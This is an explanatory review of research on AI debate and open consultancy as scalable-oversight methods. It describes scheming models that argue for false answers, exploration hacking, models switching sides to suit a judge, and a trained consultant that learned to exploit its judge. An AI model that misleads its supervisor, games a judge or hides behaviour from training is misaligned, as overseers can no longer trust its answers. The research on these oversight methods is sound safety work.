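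People may not find true answers more persuasive than false ones if nobody argues the other side. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discuss five of them with an assistant that argued for an assigned answer. Over four experiments, they found only limited evidence that the assistant was more persuasive when it argued for the truth, and the advantage appeared only when participants were already very confident in their own answers.

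In the first experiment, one group of students had four conversations with a model that was always right, and then a fifth in which it might argue for either answer. In the fifth, the model shifted the students' confidence towards its answer by 45 points on average, and by 46 points among the 24 students for whom its answer was false. The sample was small, and the researchers had picked questions that people find hard. Students in a trial run got only 47% right, which is worse than guessing, so intuition often favoured the false answer. The result still suggests that an answer isn't more persuasive just because it is true, and that any advantage honest debaters have must come largely from the opponent or from the judge's ability to check claims.

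Carro and colleagues (2026) found a similar hint when they had panels of model judges discuss a question. When all the judges were copies of the same model, a lone judge with the right answer gave way to the majority more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer, even though the judges with the right answer had been more confident beforehand. Conformity alone should affect both equally. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive when everyone has the same abilities and information. But the pattern reversed on panels of different models, so the effect may depend on errors that copies of a model share.

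### Truth and belief come apart

In all these experiments, "honest" means that the experimenter assigned the debater the true answer to defend. In ordinary use, a person is honest if they say what they believe, even if it is false. If a shop raises a price by 20% and then cuts it by 20%, for example, the final price is lower. A debater could argue for that answer or for a false one, and in either case might or might not believe it, which gives four possibilities.

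| | The debater believes its answer | The debater doesn't believe its answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is true** | A sincere, correct case: it has worked out that the price is lower and argues for "lower" | An insincere, correct case: it thinks the changes cancel out but has to argue for "lower" |
| **The answer is false** | An honest mistake: it thinks the changes cancel out and argues for "the same" | A lie: it knows that the price is lower but argues for "the same" |

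Splitting ratings by truth compares arguments for true answers with arguments for false ones. But capable models usually know the right answer, so the comparison is mostly between sincere arguments for true answers and lies. The model in Kenton and colleagues' main experiments answered 84% of the closed questions correctly when asked directly. It therefore believes its position 84% of the time when assigned the true answer and disbelieves it 84% of the time when assigned the false one. If models argue badly for things they don't believe, the effect will look like an advantage for truth.

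The informative cases are those where a model argues for a wrong answer it believes or a right answer it believes is wrong, because they separate truth from belief. Kenton and colleagues' open debates include some of these cases. Judges were less accurate when the protagonist had picked the wrong answer, but those questions were probably also harder. Another approach is to use questions with no agreed right answer, so that only belief can vary.

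### Debating questions of opinion

Carro, Mester and colleagues took this approach in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, a year before their study with human judges. They asked whether models are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe. They reasoned that if a debater sincerely believes a wrong answer, it may argue as well as its opponent, and debate then loses the asymmetry it relies on.

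They started with 300 questions from three existing collections. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Others were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

To find out what a model believed, the researchers asked it each question five times, requiring a clear position in at most 50 words, and took its most common answer. They then reworded the question to see whether the answer changed. If any of the four models was inconsistent, they discarded the question, which left 145 questions. The models' answers were very stable when the same question was repeated. The four averaged between 0.01 and 0.02 on a measure of randomness that runs from 0, for perfect consistency, to about 1.1.

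The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was the only judge. Every pair of debaters argued every question from both sides. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words and could not concede. In the main version, both debaters wrote their arguments at the same time, and the judge read each debate twice with the order swapped.

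o3 was the strongest with a rating of 111, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 at 13, GPT-4o at −35 and Gemini at −88. The researchers then split each debater in two, as Khan and colleagues had, but according to belief instead of truth. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for the position they had taken in the belief test. The same was true in consultancy, whether a model had chosen its position or had it assigned.

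They also ran debates in which the second speaker could read the first speaker's argument before replying. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more often than chance would allow, so these results are less reliable, but they show that the advantage of arguing for one's own view didn't track debating skill. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were about equally persuasive when they argued for their own views, but Claude's overall rating was much lower because it did worse when arguing against its own views. o3, the strongest debater, and Gemini, one of the two weakest, both lost relatively little by arguing against theirs.

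### Models pick the side they think the judge will like

Before some of the debates and consultancies, the researchers let a model choose its position. They told it to convince the judge, whom they described as someone likely to disagree with it. For example, they told a model that had put duty ahead of retribution that the judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice.

When given a description of the judge, models often abandoned their own position for the one that would appeal to that judge. Without the description, they rarely changed sides. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini switched more often when they had no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debates. Only the debaters received the description. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was instructed to be objective.

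This is a problem for any design in which the model picks its own answer, because the model may pick the answer it expects to win with instead of the one it believes. Kenton and colleagues avoided the problem in 2024 by using the answer the model gave to the plain question, with no mention of a judge. In training, though, a model would learn about the judge from its rewards, even without a description of the judge. The effect may be weaker on factual questions, where a model risks losing to an opponent that can prove it wrong, but Carro's group didn't test those.

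### Better arguments that lost

The researchers also asked another model, GPT-5-chat, to compare individual arguments without telling it who wrote them. Each pair contained one debater's arguments for and against its own view on the same question. GPT-5-chat usually preferred the argument *against* the debater's own view, finding it clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

Models won more often when they argued for their beliefs, but another model rated their arguments higher when they argued for positions they didn't believe. Carro and colleagues suggest that this may resemble human lying, which takes effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, though they doubt that the comparison carries over to models.

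A simpler explanation is that the judge agreed with the debaters from the start. Most chatbots would give the same answer to many of the questions, such as whether a personal trainer should claim more certifications than they have or whether a judge should take a bribe. The four debaters seem to have had similar priorities, such as putting the law ahead of a promise. If the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared them, a debater arguing for its own view was also arguing for the judge's, and could win with a worse argument.

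In the simultaneous debates, Haiku gave 24 verdicts on each question and favoured the same position in 84.5% of them on average, although the debaters differed a lot in skill. The researchers take this as a sign that its prior beliefs influenced its verdicts. This isn't conclusive by itself, because the same would happen if all four models argued more convincingly for a view they shared. But then one would expect their arguments for that view to look better in the separate comparison, and they looked worse.

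Swapping sides doesn't remove this problem, though it makes the overall ratings fair because every debater gets the easy side as often as the hard one. If the easy side is also the one that debaters believe, splitting the ratings by belief puts the easy sides in one group and the hard sides in the other. Asking Haiku for its own opinion before any debate would have helped show how much of the gap was there already.

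The researchers acknowledge that the belief test has limits too. It measures whether a model gives the same answer repeatedly, which may be only a habit of phrasing. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) found that models were much more likely to side with a user who argued with them than with one who just asked for their opinion. Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro took clear positions when asked directly but gave them up under argument, while Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept theirs. A position that a model drops after a few objections isn't much of a belief, but Carro's group would have counted it as one if it survived rewording.

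Because the questions have no right answers, the experiment can't measure judge accuracy either. Carro's group conclude that their results support the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. That goes further than the evidence, since the results rest on one model's verdicts on questions it probably already had a view about.

A better test would keep the assigned answer fixed and vary only whether the debater believes it. Researchers could find questions on which two equally skilled models disagree, have each defend the same answer against the same opponent, and see whether the one that believes the answer wins more often. On factual questions, the same design would show whether a model that believes a false answer defends it more persuasively than one that believes it is false.

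## Can an AI with no opponent be trusted to choose its own answer?

A model that chooses its own answer can deliberately mislead its supervisor by arguing for a false one, with no opponent to challenge it. In *Open consultancy*, posted in March 2024, Fabien Roger argued that the arrangement can still work if developers train the model to be as convincing as possible and if true answers are easier to argue for than false ones. Under those conditions, the model is most convincing when it tells the truth, whatever its own aims are.

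Roger had in mind a model that knows more than the people checking it and may be scheming, which means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate.

### How the training works

Each question has two possible answers. The model picks one and writes a justification. A judge, whom the developers trust but who knows less than the model, reads the justification and estimates the probability that the answer is right. That estimate is the model's reward. After training, the developers no longer need the judge. They ask the model which answer it would choose to justify, and take that as the final answer.

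In assigned consultancy, a coin toss still decides which answer the model argues for after training, and the judge's verdict on the model's case becomes the answer. Every answer depends on one reading of that case by a judge who may misunderstand it. In open consultancy, judges' misunderstandings do harm only if they are regular enough to change what the model learns.

In the question about the shop's prices, "lower" is right and "the same" is wrong. If the best argument for "lower" would make the judge 80% confident in it, and the best argument for "the same" would make the judge 55% confident in that, a scheming model that argues for "the same" earns 0.55 instead of 0.80, so training makes that choice rarer.

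Let R be how convincing the best case for the right answer is, and W how convincing the best case for the wrong answer is. Roger claims that a fully trained model that knows both numbers gives the right answer if and only if R is greater than W. The table compares this with assigned consultancy, for a judge who accepts any answer they rate above 50%.

| R (right answer) | W (wrong answer) | Assigned consultancy is right | Open consultancy is right |
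|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 100% of the time | 100% of the time |
| 90% | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 50% | As often as the model wants |
| 70% | 90% | 50% | 0% |

If the judge gives the case for the true answer 90% and the case for the false answer 70%, it accepts both, so a yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish them. But an AI that chooses its own answer is rewarded with the judge's estimate, which is 20 points higher for the true answer, and training can use that difference. Assigned consultancy could match this only if the judge knew how convincing true cases usually are and accepted only those above, say, 80%.

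Assigned consultancy does better when W equals or exceeds R. Roger responds that anyone who knew this was true of a question should have tossed a coin instead of consulting an AI. But people seldom know it, because a judge who finds the case for a false answer 90% convincing cannot tell it from an equally convincing case for a true one.

### When the judge is noisy

So far, open consultancy is an improved form of consultancy. Roger also claims that it sometimes beats debate, using three toy models. In the first, the convincingness of the true case is normally distributed with mean ε and standard deviation σ, and that of the false case with mean −ε and the same σ. Because ε is much smaller than σ, true answers are only slightly more convincing on average, while the judge's reactions vary a lot.

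Suppose ε is 0.1 and σ is 1. Debate picks the right answer when the true case happens to score higher than the false one. The difference between the scores averages 0.2, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so

chance that debate is right = Φ(0.2/1.41) ≈ 56%

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. An open consultant can expect 0.1 from arguing for the truth and −0.1 from arguing for the falsehood. It therefore always argues for the truth and is right 100% of the time, with the same judge.

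However, the model has to detect the difference. It would need about 200 judgements of each kind for a gap of 0.2 to be twice its standard error, although it can pool what it learns across many questions.

Roger calls the assumptions somewhat unrealistic. The noise in the two scores has to be independent, the model must be unable to predict it, and putting the two cases side by side must not change how convincing either one is. The result is very sensitive to the second assumption. If the model could predict the noise perfectly, it would choose the higher-scoring side on every question and be right 56% of the time, as in debate. If it could predict a quarter of the variance in the scores, it would be right 61% of the time. Predicting even 1% of the variance would reduce its accuracy to 92%. Truth's advantage is so small that a little knowledge of the judge's quirks can outweigh it, and a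 model that trains for long against one fixed judge has ample opportunity to learn them. A bigger advantage would give more protection. If ε were as large as σ, the model would still be right 92% of the time with perfect prediction.

### When the judge has an unknown weakness

The second toy model resembles the QuALITY experiments, in which the AI quotes from a long text that the judge can't see. This judge reads only Spanish, and few of the texts are in Spanish. A Spanish quotation that supports the right answer makes the judge certain, and any other quotation leaves the judge at 50%. The AI has no information about the judge's limitation, so the judge seems to recognise the truth at random.

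If 2% of the texts are in Spanish, debate is right on those and on half of the rest, or 51% in total. An open consultant that argues for the right answer earns 0.51 on average, and one that argues for the wrong answer earns at most 0.50. The difference is tiny, but arguing for the wrong answer never has an advantage, so a fully trained model always picks the right one.

The idea resembles a spot check, where an inspector who understands one file in fifty can deter lying in the other forty-nine if nobody knows which file the inspector understands. The approach fails once the model works out which texts the judge can read, because it can then lie about the others without being caught.

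### Why an assigned side discourages reasoning

Roger's third toy model concerns chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers. It uses a mathematical statement that only a long calculation can settle, and the result is hard to guess. If the experimenter assigns the model a side and the model starts the calculation in front of the judge, it has a 50% chance of proving its own side wrong.

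Suppose the judge gives 90% to an answer that a full calculation supports and 10% to one that it refutes, while a fluent argument with no calculation gets 60% for either side. A model assigned an answer at random averages 0.5 if it shows the calculation and 0.6 if it makes the fluent argument, so training teaches it to start from the conclusion and write a case for it. An open consultant can do the calculation first and then choose the side it supports, which earns 0.9. The judge might also encourage this, since reasoning that starts without an obvious conclusion could be a sign of good faith. Roger calls this version "CoT-before" open consultancy.

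The penalty applies to reasoning the judge sees. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, debaters and consultants could think privately and the judge read only their arguments, so an assigned model could do the calculation without revealing which side it had been assigned. Roger therefore expects the largest benefit for models with no private scratchpad. But even with one, a model assigned the wrong side still has to start from its conclusion and work backwards when it writes its public argument.

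### Khan's objection: one-sided arguments can both convince

Akbir Khan, who had discussed the draft with Roger, objected in the comments that how convincing an argument is depends on the judge and the protocol. The same argument may persuade a judge who reads it alone but fail when the judge also reads an opponent's argument.

Khan's example was whether the square root of 3 is rational. It is irrational, but an expert could write a plausible argument for either answer. A false proof might list 1.7, 1.73, 1.732 and so on, note that each is a fraction, and conclude that the number they approach must be a fraction too. A judge who knows little mathematics may accept this proof, and may also accept the real one if shown it separately. In a debate, the judge can't accept both, and the opponent can point out that a sequence of fractions may approach a number that isn't a fraction.

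In a debate, the judge divides their belief between the two sides, so the probabilities add up to 100%. Consultancy has no such constraint, so R and W could both be 95%. Khan saw no reason to believe that R exceeds W there, but added that if it does, both kinds of consultancy will work and there is little to argue about. If R doesn't exceed W, assigned consultancy is better, because a scheming model that can choose its side will exploit every chance it gets.

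The evidence is mixed on whether R exceeds W, that is, whether consultants convince judges of true cases more often than false ones. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human consultants convinced judges of about 88% of true cases and 40% of false ones, which seems to support Roger. But in Carro and colleagues' 2026 study, Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well with both.

But averages can't show whether a trained model can be trusted to choose its own answer, because it chooses question by question. Suppose that on 80% of questions, judges accept the true case 95% of the time and the false case 30% of the time, while on the other 20% they accept the true case 60% of the time and the false case 80% of the time. The averages are 88% and 40%, the same as with the human consultants. A fully trained open consultant would be right on 80% of questions, compared with 74% for assigned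 consultancy. But all its mistakes would be on questions where people find the falsehood more convincing, so a person who checked its answers by reading its justifications would tend to approve the wrong ones.

Roger agreed that debate will probably work better in practice for very capable AIs, especially if they don't gain much from chain-of-thought, because it often matters how arguments interact. Roger considered it an empirical question when this starts to matter and for which tasks. Roger also conceded that the post may have overstated how far open consultancy dominates assigned consultancy, and changed an "always" to "usually". Roger still thought that people should be able to identify and exclude the kinds of question on which their judges have no signal.

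The two also had different problems in mind. Khan thought open consultancy was a better baseline for AI control, the study of how to use a model safely when it may be working against its users and they can check only part of its work. In scalable oversight, the problem is that the judge lacks expertise. Roger's assumptions fit a judge who could recognise a bad argument given enough time much better than one who never could.

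### Michael's reply: trained debaters choose too

Julian Michael defended the coin toss under the post as a way of measuring judges. He liked open consultancy as a baseline but thought Roger had compared it with the wrong kind of debate. In debate training, unlike in the experiments, the reward for winning would also shape how the model chooses its answer. The model would learn, much as in the 2018 proposal, to pick the answer most likely to convince the judge and defend it against the next most likely.

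This removes most of the advantage in the first two toy models. If a true answer wins 56% of debates, a debater that can't predict the judge's noise will learn to choose the true answer every time, just as the open consultant does. Roger hadn't considered using debate as a reward signal in this way and agreed that it gets the benefits of open consultancy.

Michael suggested that a debater could also reason before it commits to an answer, by sampling many chains of thought and seeing which answers they reach. Roger thought this was a good way to find support for the right answer but possibly a terrible way to find support for the wrong one, since honest reasoning may hardly ever lead there. The debater on the wrong side would have to write a justification after the fact, while its opponent could show the reasoning that led to its answer. On some tasks, Roger said, that reasoning would be such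 strong evidence that it "starts to get weird to call that 'debate'".

Michael could also imagine consultancy catching up with debate during training, or the two methods making different kinds of errors. Experiments where researchers picked the answers in advance wouldn't detect either outcome.

### Combining the two methods

One of two hybrids Roger proposed is distilled debate, in which developers train a model to predict who would win a debate and use its prediction as the answer, without holding the debate. With the noisy judge, a real debate is right 56% of the time, but a model that can tell which answer is true and knows that true answers win slightly more often will always predict a win for the true answer. The prediction also reflects how each side would attack the other's mistakes, which an open consultant's reward does not. A commenter on the post mentioned chess, where distillation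 can improve performance by reducing noise in the expert.

The drawback is that people get a prediction that one side would win, without a transcript of the arguments that would have let them see why. The model also loses the benefit of reasoning openly before it commits.

The other hybrid keeps the debate. A model trained by open consultancy works through the question, and the judge reads its reasoning along with the arguments of two ordinary debaters, who may also argue about that reasoning. Because a person or weaker model still makes the final decision, the process is easier to follow, but noise in the judge's decisions affects the result again. Roger also expected the debaters' arguments about the reasoning to be less truth-seeking than usual debate arguments.

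### The likeness to ordinary chatbot training

Roger points out that open consultancy is nearly what companies already do when they use human feedback to train a model to follow instructions. The model chooses what to write, and a reward model, which predicts human scores, rates it. For questions that need a justification, the rating roughly measures how convincing the answer is to the reward model.

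The match isn't perfect, because a reward model also responds to things other than convincingness, such as tone. It may also have learned the right answers to many of the questions, from its training text or from answers people supplied, so it can reward a correct answer whether or not the argument is good. Scalable oversight is meant for questions where nobody has those answers.

Arnesen and colleagues, like Michael's group, treat assigned consultancy as a stand-in for training on human feedback, but only open consultancy imitates how the model arrives at its answer in that training. If the likeness holds, open consultancy should share the known faults of human feedback, including flattery and confident mistakes that sound right. Under Roger's condition, this happens when the flattering or confident answer is the more convincing one.

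Training the judge is also difficult. If it learns from an open consultant that is nearly always right, it will learn to trust everything the consultant argues for, which makes its verdict useless as a reward. Suppose a strong argument is four times as likely to come from the right side as from the wrong one, and a weak argument is half as likely. A judge that starts at even odds will put the chance that the consultant is right at 80% after a strong argument and 33% after a weak one. A judge that starts at 95% will end at 99% or 90%, so a weak argument barely lowers the consultant's reward.

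Roger proposes that the judge score each case as if a coin toss had picked the side. Developers would train the judge on similar questions with known answers, using a consultant that defends randomly assigned sides. So if the judge needs training, open consultancy still needs assigned wrong answers, even though the model that answers people's questions learns to choose its own side.

### Failures it shares with debate

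Roger lists three ways both methods can fail. One is that a model may be able to cause a catastrophe with just a few actions. Training corrects bad behaviour over many examples, so the correction may come too late if one or two wrong answers are enough. An opponent doesn't solve this, because a debater could deliberately argue badly against a falsehood a few times before training removed the habit.

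Another problem is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain behaviours during training so that training can't reinforce them. Rewarding good arguments has no effect if the model never produces one. Two copies of a model have opposite incentives in a debate, but as Roger notes, that doesn't mean they want to beat each other.

Finally, models may become so persuasive that they argue equally well for right and wrong answers. Khan objects that a lone model reaches this point much sooner than two debaters do, because no opponent contradicts it.

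### Has anyone tested Roger's predictions?

Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on QuALITY, and a 50% probability that the version with reasoning first would beat both on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Both predictions assume training by reinforcement learning. The QuALITY prediction also excludes tricks that make it easier for the model to learn the judge's reactions, and the GPQA prediction assumes a judge that is less capable than the model or has fewer resources.

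Roger's main evidence came from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, which found that a GPT-4-Turbo judge was more convinced by consultants defending the right answer, even after the researchers selected for persuasive arguments. The gap in win rates shrank with more selection, but Roger expected, without having measured it, that the gap would grow in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of winning and the chance of losing. Roger considers this the natural scale for the reward. If win rates go from 90% and 70% to 99% and 95%, for example, the gap falls from 20 percentage points to 4, but in log odds it rises from 1.35 to 1.65. On that scale, the small gap between two very convincing cases still gives the model a good reason to choose the true one.

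Roger also expected models of that size to be bad at predicting when a wrong answer would be more convincing. That assumption matters a lot in the toy model with the noisy judge. It looks less safe now that Carro and colleagues have seen models switch sides to suit a judge described to them.

Nobody seems to have tested either prediction as Roger stated it. Kenton and colleagues measured open consultancy in 2024 on QuALITY and GPQA, and found that judges were about equally convinced by right and wrong choices. But they trained no models, so the consultant never had to learn which answer was easier to defend. Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants on QuALITY, but assigned them the side to argue.

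In 2026, Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy as their main baseline because the consultant has no critic but doesn't have to defend answers it would reject. They, too, ran it without training, on programming and logic puzzles. The closest example of a trained open consultant is the lone model in the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, which learned to exploit its judge and became less accurate than a model trained by debate. This counts against Roger's general argument, but the experiment used mathematics problems and a private scratchpad, so Roger's predictions about QuALITY and GPQA remain open.

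## What happens when one debater chooses its answer and another must oppose it?

In open debate, as in open consultancy, a model chooses which answer to defend, but an opponent must then argue for the other answer. If the model chooses the wrong answer, the opponent defends the right one and can point out the mistake. If the model chooses the right answer, the opponent has to defend the wrong one and may persuade the judge to accept it. Capable models choose correctly more often than not, so the opponent usually defends the wrong answer.

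Kenton et al. (2024) measured roughly how much an opponent helps and harms the judge, but only for models not trained to debate.

### Open debates made from old ones

Kenton and colleagues sampled 128 questions from each of nine tasks and gave each question one right and one wrong answer. Three tasks were extractive, five were closed, and one was multimodal, with questions about images. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the consultant and both debaters. Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 each served as judge, though only Pro 1.5 could read images.

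The researchers made the open versions from assigned debates and consultancies they had already run. They counted the debater model's answer when asked directly as its choice, and gave it the article for extractive questions. Its answers were right on 88% of extractive, 84% of closed and 71% of multimodal questions. For open consultancy, they kept only the sessions in which the consultant had defended the model's choice. For open debate, they kept every debate and called the debater defending that choice the protagonist.

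Open debate reuses the debates and verdicts from assigned debate, so its overall judge accuracy is the same. The relabelling only shows how often judges corrected the protagonist's mistakes. Open consultancy's accuracy changes because the filter removes sessions in which the consultant defended an answer it wouldn't have chosen. But judges in the remaining sessions weren't told that the consultant would have chosen the answer it defended, so they couldn't become more trusting, as people probably would with a model that is usually right.

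### What the opponent adds and what it costs

In open consultancy, judges were very accurate when the consultant had chosen the right answer and inaccurate when it had chosen the wrong one. They found the consultant about equally convincing either way, so their verdicts were little evidence of whether it was right. When a second debater argued against the chosen answer, judges were slightly less accurate if that answer was right and much more accurate if it was wrong.

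Overall accuracy does not show this. On extractive questions, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On closed and multimodal questions, Gemini Pro 1.5, the strongest judge, was about equally accurate with both, while the weaker judges did better with consultancy.

The formula for judge accuracy, p·a + (1 − p)·b, shows why. An opponent lowers a, the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and raises b, the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. But b has little weight when the model is usually right, because p is then high. The values of a and b below are invented but follow the pattern of the results.

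| | a | b | Accuracy if p = 88% | Accuracy if p = 84% | Accuracy if p = 71% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 90% | 25% | 82% | 80% | 71% |
| Open debate | 82% | 55% | 79% | 78% | 74% |

Suppose the model chooses the right answer to 840 of 1,000 questions. The opponent makes the judge reject an additional 8% of the 840 right answers, which loses about 67 correct verdicts, and an additional 30% of the 160 wrong answers, which gains 48. Debate therefore produces about 19 fewer correct verdicts, even though its judge is far better at spotting mistakes. With these values of a and b, debate is more accurate only if the model is right less than 79% of the time.

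The comparison changes if the judge's approval is the model's reward. In the invented example, a right answer wins approval 90% of the time under consultancy and a wrong one 75% of the time, so being right raises the approval rate by 15 percentage points. Under debate, the figures are 82% and 45%, a difference of 37 points. In general, the difference is a + b − 1, which doesn't depend on p. Kenton and colleagues similarly predict that training with open consultancy is more likely to amplify a model's mistakes.

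In practice, a and b depend on the questions. Judges were about as accurate in open consultancy as in assigned consultancy when consultants defended right answers, but less accurate when they defended wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because the questions a model gets wrong are harder than average. If so, a test with assigned answers overstates how often judges would catch a model's own mistakes.

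The same problem probably makes the opponent less useful. The opponent is a copy of the protagonist, so when the protagonist is wrong, the opponent is usually defending a correct answer that it would itself have rejected. An opponent that knew it was right might do better.

### How a comment exposed a bug

Kenton and colleagues described the work on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, on 8 July 2024. Roger found it odd that, on closed questions, weak judges who had heard an open consultant were only about as accurate as the same judges answering without help. They would have done better by simply trusting the consultant, and Roger guessed that they were too suspicious.

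The comment led the researchers to check their code, and they found a mistake. They had used the weak judge's answers instead of the consultant's to decide which sessions counted as open. When GPT-3.5 was the judge, for example, the "open consultant" defended whatever GPT-3.5 would have said.

This replaces the consultant's p with the judge's in the formula. If a weak judge is right 65% of the time without help, the invented values for consultancy give an accuracy of 67%, so the consultant appears to add almost nothing. The same values give 80% when p is the consultant's 84%.

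After the correction, weak judges in open consultancy were about as accurate as the consultant answering directly, which put open consultancy ahead of open debate for those judges. The protagonist also won slightly more often. Judge accuracy in debate didn't change, because the researchers' only error there was labelling the wrong debater as protagonist in some debates. The NeurIPS 2024 proceedings version has the corrected figures and is the one to cite. The first preprint has the old ones.

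A judge who accepted every answer the consultant gave would have been as accurate as the consultant, so open consultancy's lead is not evidence that the judges were checking the consultant's arguments. The judges had low accuracy when the consultant was wrong, which suggests that they mostly were not checking them.

Roger wasn't surprised that open consultancy did badly when the consultant was mistaken, because it is meant to find out what a model believes and can't catch the model's errors. The researchers replied that they scored the judge's verdict because a model would receive that feedback in training. Roger also found it unclear what open debate was meant to add to ordinary debate, which is a fair complaint because the experiment reused ordinary debates.

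Roger most wanted to see someone train a consultant to be as convincing as possible and check whether it learns to defend answers it thinks are wrong. Roger thought a small extra reward for bad answers would make the experiment better. If the consultant stayed honest despite that reward, its honesty would be something the training favours rather than luck.

### Letting the critic agree

A debater forced to oppose the other's answer attacks right answers as well as wrong ones, which makes judges reject more right answers. Following Kenton's suggestion, Elasky and colleagues removed this requirement in their 2026 experiments. The same model played proposer and critic. After the critic took its stance, both gave two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model from the same developer judged the solution. The baseline was open consultancy with the same solution. The judge could see the whole problem,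 as in Kenton's closed tasks.

They used 976 competitive-programming problems from the CodeContests+ dataset, where a program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. They also used the 120 puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set, where a model must work out a rule from example grids and produce the exact output grid.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) describe the same project in a forum post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which they rewrote in June to add mathematics. The table gives their results on code and puzzles as macro-F1 scores out of 100, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything.

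| Debater and judge | Task | Right when answering alone (debater, judge) | Judge's score with open consultancy | Judge's score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | 76.6 | 90.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | 61.5 | 77.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | 77.7 | 79.1 |
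| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | 74.1 | 73.9 |

Debate improved the judge's score by 14 to 16 points in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two, where the experiment could have missed a gain of less than about 3 to 5 points. The gain for the larger Qwen pair depends partly on the judge's prompt, which originally contained several warnings, such as to treat the proposer's defence as biased. When the researchers removed these warnings, the consultancy score rose from 69 to 77 and the debate score hardly changed. The gain fell to 7 points, which they consider the more reliable estimate.

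The extra computing power doesn't seem to explain the gain. On code, with the larger Qwen pair, two independent consultants, each defending its own solution, did no better than one consultant. With the smaller pair, they did worse.

Elasky and colleagues looked for the source of the improvement by comparing judges who saw only the solution with judges who also saw the critic's first message. The larger Qwen pair's judge accepted too many wrong answers when it saw only the solution. Adding the critic's message cut its acceptance rate for wrong answers by 35 percentage points and left its rate for right answers about the same. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate fell by 20.5 points for wrong answers and rose by 12 points for right ones.

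Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, had been rejecting correct solutions to puzzles it couldn't solve itself. With the critic, it accepted correct solutions 33 points more often, but also accepted wrong ones 8.5 points more often. The improvement seems to have come from the critic agreeing with good solutions, which an opponent that must always object can't do.

### When a critic helps

Models are often better at checking solutions than at producing them. In the five pairings, the debater models solved 60% to 74% of the problems, but they scored 76 to 91 when judging whether solutions were right. This gap does not guarantee that a critic will help, because it was also present in the two pairings in which debate failed.

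The gap between the critic and the judge did predict the results. Elasky and colleagues compared the critic's verdicts with those of a judge who saw only the solution. Where debate helped, the critic was clearly better. It was less than one point better for the smaller Qwen pair and slightly worse for gpt-oss.

They add a second condition, that the judge must check the critic's claims rather than just summarise them. They sampled transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict and recorded whether it had worked through the problem itself. In the three successful pairings, judges did so in 78% to 100% of cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the smaller Qwen judge in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates.

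In the first version of the post, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal give an example of a judge who did check. The problem was to construct a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. (A node's subtree is the node itself and everything below it.) The proposer's program treated s as impossible only if it was smaller than n. But the smallest possible s is 2n − 1, which comes from a tree with all the other nodes attached directly to the root. The root's subtree has n nodes, and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has one.

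Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs, found no problem and accepted the program. The critic stated the true minimum and gave an input on which the program fails. The judge then derived the minimum itself and tried n = 3 and s = 3, which is impossible because the smallest total is 5. It rejected the program. The critic only had to find an error the judge could check, not solve the whole problem.

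The gpt-oss judge failed to check a similar objection. The critic pointed out that a program gave the right result for every n from 1 upwards but not for n = 0, when its loop never runs and the program prints 4. The judge's table of checks listed a special case for n = 0 that wasn't in the code, and the judge confidently dismissed the objection.

### Do the judges check, or defer to a better critic?

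These examples suggest that debate works by giving the judge something to check. Other results fit a less favorable explanation, in which the judge mostly adopts the opinion of a better-informed critic.

In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic scored within 3 points of the critic's own score. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of answers of a given kind that it labels correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop is inevitable, because a critic tends to be wrong on hard questions. Still, Elasky and colleagues conclude in the June version of the post that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping", even though its prompt told it to be critical of both sides. This fits badly with their finding, from reviewing transcripts, that the same judge nearly always did its own working. Perhaps the judge does the working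 but lets the critic's opinion influence its conclusion.

Replacing the judge gives some evidence about how the gap between critic and judge affects debate. Elasky and colleagues kept the transcripts from the larger Qwen pair and had Qwen3.5-122B, the debater model, judge them. The score for consultancy rose from 69 to 81, while the score for debate stayed at about 84, so debate's advantage shrank from 14 points to 3. This is better evidence than a comparison between pairings because only the judge changed. It also suggests that the critic's ability limits the judge's score, and that a judge nearly as good as the critic has little to learn from it.

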